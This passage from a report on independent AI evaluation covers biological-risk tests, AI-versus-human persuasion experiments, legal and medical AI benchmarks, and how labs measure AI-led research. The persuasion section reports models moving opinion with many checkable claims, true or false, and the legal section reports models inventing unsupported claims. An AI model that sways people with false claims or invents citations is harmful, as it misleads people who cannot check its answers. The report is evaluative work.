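Knowledge tests are much faster. SecureBio, a non-profit, had access to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. SecureBio found that the model beat every expert's score on tests of specialist knowledge, while its results on longer, more practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the next model set records on three of the four knowledge tests. These scores don't contradict the trial's result, because a beginner with access to expert knowledge may still lack the manual skill to use it or not know which of the model's suggestions to ignore.

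SecureBio's rules address several weaknesses of outside testing. It keeps some tasks private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks to look for leaks. It sometimes asks developers to cover its costs but doesn't accept payment that depends on results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information but can't remove an unfavourable finding. That rule would be hard to apply at Anthropic, which lets SecureBio publish only with permission.

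Most information about biological tests still comes from developers' own reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked three of the most detailed reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know about such a test (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025). Two of the researchers usually judged each test separately. All three settled disagreements, and the companies could then object to the judgments.

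Between them, the reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that number. The best-described test in Google's report met five of the 19 that applied to it. No report met any of the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The comparison measures how well companies describe their tests, so a careful test described in little detail would score badly.

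Missing details can change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory work, and so looked no better than its predecessor, o1, which also scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later gave both models the harder version, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Reed and colleagues added the expert scores that Google's report had left out, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others.

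A developer also decides how much danger is acceptable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" a threat actor. It now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new threshold may be more sensible, but a company that changes its threshold as its models improve needs an outside check more than one that doesn't. The Next Web also reports that the Anthropic trust with the power to demand an outside audit of Anthropic's reports had not used it.

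Outsiders can partly check such a judgement from published evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, probably falls short of the threshold, but notes that the case depends largely on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that in one automated test, the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic gave outsiders a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks.

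The reviewers want every major release to be assessed the way SecureBio described in its published report on a recent Anthropic risk report. An assessor sees the non-public data behind the company's conclusion, asks follow-up questions and publicly states how large it thinks the risk is. This checks the company's reasoning without the months that a new laboratory trial would take, but the assessor still depends on experiments the company chose to run.

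### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

Persuasion has no answer key, but a tester can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations across four experiments. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which funded the study, and others work at the University of Oxford.

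In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. Researchers randomly assigned each participant a human persuader or one of several leading AI models, without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

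| Human persuaders | Number | Shift by humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI faced strong debaters, including four world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue about, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and saw what it would have written in their place.

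AI's lead seems to come from speed. The models wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters. Opinion moved more in conversations with more checkable factual claims, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

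This leaves some doubt about what the experiment measured. People couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, so a campaigner with a file of ready answers might do better than the debaters did. The handicapped version explains the AI's lead, but the lead is still real because nobody will slow an AI down to human speed in an actual campaign. Professional canvassers also aren't used to working by text, and the participants were strangers who had agreed to take part in a paid study.

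In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation with a persuasive AI is therefore less alarming than the first results suggest, but nobody yet knows what effect repeated conversations would have.

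### How the tests measure up

| Condition | AISI's cyber range | Biology trial | SecureBio's tests | Persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write and run it | Yes | Yes, with some industry money | Yes | Yes |
| Questions held out | Yes | No questions to leak | Partly | No questions to leak |
| Covers reluctant developers | Not before release | Three developers | Not before release | Four developers' public models |
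| Bad results published | Some | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes, but few transcripts |
| Repeated and renewed | Within weeks, harder ranges planned | Not with newer models | For new models | Four rounds, not a regular programme |
| Human baseline or link to work | Estimated human time, no defenders | Real laboratory work, with a control group | Experts' scores | Skilled people on the same task |

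The persuasion experiments provide the strongest measurements. They compare AI directly with skilled people and publish the data and code behind the results, though AISI keeps most of the conversations private because they contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The researchers also needed no invitation, because they used publicly available models. AISI's cyber tests keep up with new models better, but they don't yet provide much evidence about defended networks. In biology, outsiders are good at measuring what models know but have much less evidence of what the models enable people to do.

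AISI and SecureBio have good reasons to keep their tasks secret, but this prevents readers from checking them for mistakes. FrontierMath had the same problem. As a compromise, Reed and colleagues suggest that a company publish one example with the sensitive parts blacked out and give the full details of the test to an independent body that publicly vouches for them. Government institutes could vouch for each other's tests in the same way.

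Relying on invitations is a bigger weakness, because the developer can withdraw access when it matters most, and expertise can't make up for that. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview in the spring but had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

AISI also doesn't have to publish everything it finds, although it is more open than most government testers. Security justifies withholding some results. But when an institute publishes nothing about a new model, the public can't tell whether it found nothing worrying, found something too worrying to publish, or never ran the test. A dated list of the models it has tested, without scores, would show whether it had tested the model and reveal very little else.

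## Legal work

In July 2026, Guha and colleagues called legal AI "both under-benchmarked and under-studied" in the journal PNAS. Yet law ought to be easy to test well, since law firms have money, the profession has examinations and a shared idea of competent work, and several organisations now rank AI models on legal tasks.

"Legal AI" covers general models such as Claude, which anyone can ask a legal question, and commercial tools such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which lawyers buy. A tool usually combines a model with a library of cases and statutes, a search system and the vendor's instructions. It may do better than the bare model because it finds the right case, or worse because the vendor chose a cheaper model, so the model's score doesn't show how reliable the tool is. Outsiders test general models far more thoroughly than commercial tools.

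### Short questions with known answers

LegalBench, a 2023 project led by Guha, is a public collection of legal reasoning tasks from many contributors. The tasks fall into six types: spotting whether a fact raises a legal issue, recalling a rule, applying it, predicting the outcome, interpreting legal text, and recognising an argument's purpose.

On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranked 149 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56%. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, scored 80.46%. Vals AI calls the overall score largely saturated and considers the breakdown more useful. The best models score about 92% on issue-spotting and on predicting outcomes, but none scores more than 84% on recognising what an argument does.

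Even a short answer can be hard to mark. One LegalBench question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Vals AI shows an answer marked wrong for putting Rule 5 first, although it also mentioned Rule 4. Vals AI acknowledges that the question is tricky, and a careful lawyer might have asked which notice the questioner meant.

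A high score on LegalBench is a poor guide to longer legal work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fourth on it, with 87.40%, but 67th of 91 models on Vals AI's legal research test, with 20.67%. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks 51st on LegalBench but 25th on the research test. The LegalBench tasks have also been public for three years, so some models may have been trained on them.

### Research questions

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* is closer to a junior lawyer's work. It has 208 questions about American federal and state law, nearly all of them private. A model can search case law and the web, has up to three hours per question, and must write an answer that its sources support. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics, and reviewed one another's work.

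One sample question is whether a Virginia haulage company can stop paying for two refrigerated trailers that it leases from a finance company. The trailers have broken down, their manufacturer has gone bankrupt and stopped honouring the warranty, and the lease makes the payments unconditional. One model answered that the company can't stop paying, because Virginia law treats the deal as a finance lease, which leaves the risk of a failed manufacturer with the customer. A good answer has to identify the kind of lease, find the right Virginia provisions and explain why the finance company isn't responsible for the trailers.

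Each rubric lists the points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average, and a language model checks the answer for each one. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every point. Vals AI argues that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound while leaving out something critical.

A language model grades the answers because lawyers could not grade them fast enough. At 15 minutes per answer, one lawyer would need more than two years of full-time work to grade the 18,928 answers from the 91 models.

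On 5 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 116 correct answers (55.77%), and three models tied for second with 115 (55.29%). The top six models are within five questions of one another, too close to rank. The differences between areas of law are much larger. Averaged over all the models, the pass rate was 48.8% on health law and 15.9% on family law, although the family law figure comes from only 22 questions. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as courts that disagree.

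### Harvey's benchmark and its three versions

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In each task, the model receives an instruction and a file of client papers and must produce a finished piece of work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). In one public task, the model reads the contracts of a company for sale and reports which ones restrict a change of owner. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of practice, with more than 75,000 marking criteria. Harvey has published part of the data. The leaderboards of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis use a separate private set of 120 tasks.

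As in the research test, a task counts as completed only if the work meets every criterion. Baruo (2026) reports in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* that Harvey's published results ranged from 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, lists the same models at 8.7% and 0.7% on its *Harvey LAB* leaderboard. This agreement supports Harvey's figures, but the leaderboards disagree about which of the newest models is best.

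| Test | Leader | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, run by Vals AI | Claude Fable 5 | 88.56 |
| Legal Research Bench, run by Vals AI | Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77 |
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08 |
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8 |
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Mercor | Claude Opus 5 | 17.8 |

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because answering a research question and drafting a report from a client's files are different skills, the evaluators updated their tables at different times, and not every model is in every table. With only 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points. But the same model can also get very different scores on the same 120 tasks.

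The marking explains part of this. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports that Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of the criteria but meets every criterion on only 27.08% of the tasks. If the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, as the published set does on average, the model misses about two per task. Requiring every criterion also magnifies mistakes by the language models that do the marking. If a judge wrongly rejected one sound point in 100, and its errors were independent, a perfect answer would fail about 9% of the time on a rubric with nine points but about 45% of the time on one with 60. The scores on Harvey's benchmark must therefore depend a good deal on which models do the marking.

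Faulty criteria cause similar problems. Harvey later removed 17 impossible criteria from the private set. If each was in a different task, no answer could have passed 14% of the tasks. Vals AI also found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, so they couldn't properly grade redlining, in which a lawyer shows proposed edits to a contract. Vals AI fixed the bug in both Harvey's code and its own version.

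Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also checks each piece of work against the client's papers, because a rubric of required content can't list every false statement that a model might add. Work gets zero if it contains a material hallucination, which is an invented or unsupported claim that would mislead the reader on a point of substance.

| Model | Vals AI's score (%) | Artificial Analysis's score (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
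|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.75 | 10.0 | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.33 | 13.1 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25 | 9.4 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33 | 9.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25 | 15.0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.08 | 11.1 | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00 | 7.2 | 0.75 |

The two OpenAI models keep nearly all of their score, while the first four models lose about half of theirs, probably in large part because of the hallucination check. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, and the two evaluators also use different harnesses and judges. Vals AI uses two judges, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Artificial Analysis uses three newer ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Artificial Analysis says it found little sign that judges favour models from their own developer.

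The hallucination check seems right for legal work, because a court may punish a lawyer for citing an invented case, however good the rest of the brief is. According to Artificial Analysis, Harvey's own research with lawyers found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs they preferred.

Still, a vendor's benchmark calls for some caution. Harvey decided what counts as good legal work, and its choices probably reflect the large firms that buy its product. It has less reason to favour any one model, because it can build on whichever is best. But neither Vals AI's table nor Mercor's includes Harvey's own product, so buyers can't use the benchmark to compare Harvey with CoCounsel.

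### OpenAI's model for lawyers

Astra for Law, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is both a model and a tool. It combines OpenAI's flagship model with a legal search index and special instructions, and OpenAI says vendors such as Harvey will be able to build on it (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). It is also a rare case in which a developer's claims about a legal product can be compared with outside results.

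At the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra for Law answered 54% of questions correctly in the company's own test, against 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law* says that the 200 questions came from the private validation set of Vals AI's research test, which is a separate set for practice. GPT-6 Astra's score is close to the 39.42% that Vals AI measured on the real test. Astra for Law's score may not have held up as well. In November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* put the September version at about 46% on the Legal Research Bench, but did not say who ran the test.

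If OpenAI tuned the product on the practice questions, an eight-point drop on new ones would be expected. But with about 200 questions on each side, chance could also produce a gap that large, and the September figure may have left out the check on sources that the real benchmark includes. The later version scored 53.8% when Vals AI tested it on 16 November, which would place it sixth on the table of 5 November. OpenAI fairly describes it as "a top performer" on that test, though its headline says that Astra for Law "leads in legal intelligence".

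Most vendors of legal tools have no comparable record of outside scores that a buyer could check against their advertising.

### How often a research tool invents things

In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of research tools sold by Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. They registered their plan before running the test and wrote more than 200 legal questions, some of them ordinary research questions and others containing a false premise that the tool should correct. They marked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal library.

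The 33% figure is for a Thomson Reuters tool that, as Guha and colleagues note, the company had promoted as avoiding hallucinations. Thomson Reuters responded by publishing its internally measured error rate, 10%, for the first time. With 200 questions, the standard error on 33% is about 3.3 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

The choice of questions could explain why Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers reported different error rates. Suppose a tool gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 55% of difficult ones. Its error rate is 10% if one question in ten is difficult, and 33% if 56% of them are. Both figures would be accurate, and a firm would need to know which mix is closer to its own work. The Stanford researchers published their questions, but Thomson Reuters didn't publish enough about its own to allow that comparison. The Stanford result is also old now, since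 it is about a 2024 product.

Vendors can also choose an easy test and attach a respected name to it. Paxton AI, another legal vendor, announced accuracy above 94% on the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha and colleagues, the task was to say whether one court case had explicitly overruled another, and a program that only counts words does it almost perfectly.

### Two Vals reports and the vendors who left

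In 2025 Vals AI tried to provide a regular comparison of the tools with each other and with lawyers, which the Stanford study could not. According to LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*, American law firms, including Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips, supplied questions and reference answers, and Cognia, a legal services company, supplied lawyers to do the same tasks as the tools.

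Vals AI's February 2025 report covered seven tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them, redlining, analysing transcripts, building chronologies, and researching EDGAR, the public database of American company filings. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Vecflow's Oliver took part. Vals AI's software compared anonymised answers from the tools and the lawyers with reference answers. *Legal AI in 2025* (2025), a blog post by the vendor Intellek, reports that AI did better than the lawyers on four of the seven tasks. On EDGAR research the lawyers scored 70.1% and AI scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). LexisNexis also entered its tool but withdrew it from the parts that Vals AI published.

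The October 2025 report compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on legal research. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* says that all four AI products beat the lawyers overall and were within four points of one another, with Counsel Stack slightly ahead. ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialist products. The lawyers still did better in about a third of the question categories, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

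The companies that dominate legal research were missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in and that vLex withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public.

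A vendor may have a decent reason to withdraw, such as having replaced the version the testers used. But readers can't tell whether a vendor withdrew for a reason like that or because of a bad score. If every vendor whose tool did worse than the lawyers withdrew, the published report would include only tools that did at least as well as the lawyers.

No product appears in both reports, so they can't show whether any tool improved between February and October. Vals AI doesn't seem to have published a third report on legal tools in 2026, although it has kept its tests of general models up to date. Those tests are easier to run because Vals AI can buy access to a general model and doesn't need the vendor's agreement.

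### Six choices and four kinds of tester

Guha and colleagues try to explain why legal tools remain so poorly tested. They start by noting that a test designer must make six choices, each of which can skew the result.

1. The designer picks the task. A test of summarising court opinions shows nothing about whether a tool can check that a case is still good law.

2. The designer picks the questions. The gap between 33% and 10% for Thomson Reuters may come from this choice.

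3. The designer decides how to run the systems: how many times, with what settings, and whether to report the best answer or the average.

4. The designer decides what to measure. An average can hide failure in one area of law, and a chatbot for tenants facing eviction needs a suitable tone as well as correct answers.

5. The designer picks the systems. Testing only the market leaders saves money but denies smaller rivals the chance to show that they are better.

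6. The designer decides what to publish. If the questions are public, others can check them, but developers can also train on them.

The researchers then ask who could make these choices well, and find that no single kind of institution could. This table condenses their judgements.

| Choice | Vendors | Law firms and other buyers | Academics | Governments and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
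| Questions | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| How to run it | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| What to measure | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Which systems | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| What to publish | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

Vendors have the money and engineers to run evaluations, but they want to sell their products, and each of the six choices gives them a chance to make their own tool look better. They may not know how customers use it, because lawyers have to keep their clients' papers confidential.

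Law firms know what the work involves and already have the tools. However, a firm that discovers which tool is best has an advantage over its competitors, so it has reason to keep the result to itself. A group of firms could share the costs of an evaluation, but the biggest would probably steer it towards their own kind of work, and a lawyer who practises alone might get little from it.

Academics have the skills to evaluate legal AI and no product to sell, but they can't buy most of the tools because vendors offer them only to institutions such as law firms. They also can't see much of the realistic material, which lawyers must keep confidential. Even court decisions are hard to collect in bulk, since a few private companies control comprehensive access to them in the United States. Academic journals usually require researchers to publish their questions, which makes the questions unsuitable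 for later tests, and rarely reward researchers for repeating an old test.

Governments and bar associations, which regulate lawyers, could act for the whole public and insist on testing every product, but they lack the technical staff and the money. A federal agency might also struggle with state law.

Marking legal work is also expensive for any tester because it takes trained lawyers, and several of them if the quality is a matter of opinion, as with the persuasiveness of a brief. The right answers also vary by place and change over time. Evictions in the United States fall under both state and local law, so a thorough test might need new answers for every county every year. There are more than 3,000 counties, so even 20 questions for each would mean over 60,000 answers to write and keep current. Vals AI's whole research test has 208 questions, about four for each state and the federal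 system.

The researchers suggest different remedies for different budgets. A well-funded body could run everything itself, as NIST does for face recognition. A body with a tenth of the money could organise a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the test, firms supply money and lawyers, and vendors give technical help. A body with a hundredth should pay for narrow tests of the products that people use when they can't afford a lawyer.

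The table supports the consortium, since buyers and public bodies between them are well placed to make all six choices. The suggestion about people without lawyers is also convincing. The researchers name housing, bankruptcy and child custody as areas where people are likely to ask a chatbot, and general models score worst on family law in Vals AI's test. A parent in a custody dispute usually can't check a chatbot's answer before using it, as a big firm can with its own tool.

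The paper's statement that no public benchmark covers work such as redlining contracts or answering research questions was out of date when most people read it. The journal accepted the paper in October 2025 but published it nine months later, after Harvey had released its benchmark. The paper also argues that people must mark legal work, but language models now do most of the marking on the main leaderboards. The researchers would reply that someone still has to check the models' marking, and they seem to be right, because judging errors have a large effect on strict scores. Vals AI, whose business is testing, doesn't fit neatly into any of the paper's four groups either. But it needs vendors' consent to test their tools, so its experience in 2025 supports the paper's main argument about vendors.

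### Buyers, examinations and court records

The best argument that law is better tested than the paper says is that lawyers are demanding customers. They have a professional duty to understand the technology they use. Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* quotes the company's co-founder, Nikki Shaver, as saying that firms were doing a great deal of work just to check that tools functioned. Large firms can also get early access to tools. Cooley, Ropes & Gray and Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, were among the first to use Astra for Law.

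Those checks presumably stop some bad purchases, but the results usually stay inside the firm, and a lawyer who practises alone can't run a trial of five products. Shaver, whose company supported the Vals study, thought it made no sense for firms to do this work themselves and called independent benchmarking necessary.

The bar examination has a pass mark and thousands of human candidates, which give it a better baseline than most AI tests have. Researchers reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had passed it. But bar examiners assume that a candidate who knows the rules has also learned to read a file and check sources, and that assumption doesn't hold for a model. Vendors also don't enter their tools for the examination.

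The field also has some experience with testing software. Guha and colleagues complain about missing public benchmarks but make an exception for e-discovery, the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. They also cite a 2018 study that compared three commercial services that check whether a case is still good law, and found serious errors and frequent disagreement between them. Outsiders can therefore test legal products when they have access to them.

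Courts provide evidence of AI errors that few other professions have. When a lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases, the opposing side or the judge may notice, and court records are generally public. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a co-author of the PNAS paper, as saying that over 1,700 cases have involved hallucinated material. The PNAS paper, written a year earlier, reported more than 120.

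These records show that AI causes errors in legal briefs, but they can't replace a test. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI, so the 1,700 records can't be turned into an error rate. The increase in records could reflect wider use, closer attention by judges or worse tools. Many records probably don't identify the product. A wrong summary of a real case is also much harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist, and contracts and private advice may never come before a judge.

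### How strong the testing is

| Condition | General models | Tools that lawyers buy |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write and run it | Mostly, though Harvey writes one of the main tests | Yes, but usually with the vendor's consent |
| Questions held out | Yes for the newer tests, no for LegalBench | Not after publication, in the Stanford study or Vals AI's October report |
| Covers reluctant developers | Yes | No |
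| Bad results published | Yes | By Stanford, but vendors could withdraw from the Vals reports |
| Repeated and renewed | Yes, as new models appear | Two reports in 2025, with no tool in both |
| Human baseline or link to work | Realistic tasks, but no lawyers' scores | Lawyers did the same tasks |

Evaluations of general models come close to the standard, at least for American law. They mainly lack a human baseline. Gemini 4 Argon completes 27% of Harvey's tasks, but we can't tell whether that is poor without knowing how often an experienced lawyer would meet all of about 60 criteria. That rate may be lower than lawyers would like, since the lawyers in the October 2025 study did worse than ChatGPT.

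Legal AI tools are far from well tested. Vals AI has compared them with lawyers, a comparison the general models lack, but a buyer can't find a recent outside score for most of the leading products. Better questions wouldn't fix this as long as vendors can choose whether to take part. Law firms could do the most to change this, because they already pay for the tools. If ten firms gave the same private questions to the products they use and published all the scores, no vendor would have to opt in. The firms would first have to check that their contracts allow this, and then agree to give up any advantage they get from keeping their own results private.

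## Medicine, automated AI research and environmental cost

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain can't check the answer any better than a parent who asks about a custody dispute. Medical answers need outside testing at least as much as legal ones, and they get a good deal of it, though most of the tests are ones that are easy to run. Automated AI research and the resources used to build models get much less outside testing. Outsiders can hardly see how much of an AI company's research its own models do, and they can't measure how much electricity went into training a model or what the people who labelled its data were paid.

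### Medical answers and the people who use them

OpenAI published its own medical benchmark, HealthBench, in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations that end with a message from a patient or a health worker, and the model under test writes the next reply. A group of 262 doctors wrote the marking criteria, about ten for each conversation. A reply might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or lose points for suggesting a dangerous dose. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades each reply against the criteria. OpenAI reported scores of 60% for o3, its best model at the time, and 32% for GPT-4o.

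OpenAI released the conversations and the criteria, so outsiders can rerun the test, but its questions aren't held out. OpenAI also decided what a good answer contains, supplied the judge and announced the scores. Because the marking gives partial credit, a reply can earn 60% of the points and still omit the most important warning.

MedHELM, a medical version of Stanford's HELM project, tests models on tasks from clinicians' daily work. The researchers worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from writing up visits to administration, and matched them to 35 benchmarks, some of which use hospital records that developers can't see. The nine models tested did better at writing notes and explaining things to patients than at supporting clinical decisions. This is third-party testing on realistic material, but it evaluates what the models write without involving patients.

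In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, University of Oxford researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what was probably wrong and what they would do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally turn to, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion from the chatbot.

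The participants were acting out an illness, and real patients may describe their symptoms more fully. The models were also old by the time the paper was published. GPT-4o had come out 21 months earlier, in May 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is so wide that a benchmark score alone is poor evidence of how well a chatbot helps the public.

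Clinicians may benefit more from using a model than patients do. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The study was much closer to ordinary care than any benchmark, but it isn't third-party evidence, because OpenAI made the model inside the tool and helped run the study.

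A general chatbot normally needs none of this before it goes on sale. In the United States and the European Union, the rules for medical devices depend on the purpose the maker states. Software sold to find tumours in scans has to satisfy a regulator. A chatbot whose maker says it doesn't replace a doctor usually doesn't have to, however many people ask it about their symptoms, and the maker can still advertise a high HealthBench score.

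### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Medical researchers can buy the product they want to test, but the work that AI models do inside AI companies isn't for sale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how far AI is speeding up AI development. One example it gives is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. But a model that can rerun a study, which is a prerequisite for original research, may still be unable to think of a study worth running. Anthropic concludes that the evidence has to come from inside companies like itself.

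In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a six-point scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reached AL3 or above, and none reached AL5.

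The method leaves a lot to judgement. Roughly 64% of the work must be at AL3, and the difference between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of degree. If the rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work to AL4, the headline figure would rise by about six points. The rater was Claude, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

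The share of work that AI leads also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose a project has nine routine coding jobs of one hour each and one design problem that takes 30 hours. If the AI leads all nine jobs and none of the design, it leads 90% of the project by number of tasks but 23% by hours. The share can also rise without people doing any less. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and some were presumably running experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Engineers who trust the model more may also stop directing each step, which moves a task from AL3 to AL4 even if the model is no better at it.

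OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a percentage. In September it announced in its post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined, human-directed research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. If that share was the same in October, when OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than one in five of all the tasks they attempted without help.

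A company that announces such a milestone picks the tasks, decides which are well defined and judges which ones succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic both gain from looking advanced to investors, but a very high figure would also strengthen the case for regulating them, so it's hard to tell whether any bias would raise or lower the figure.

### An inspection with most of the evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced that it was giving METR's staff nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

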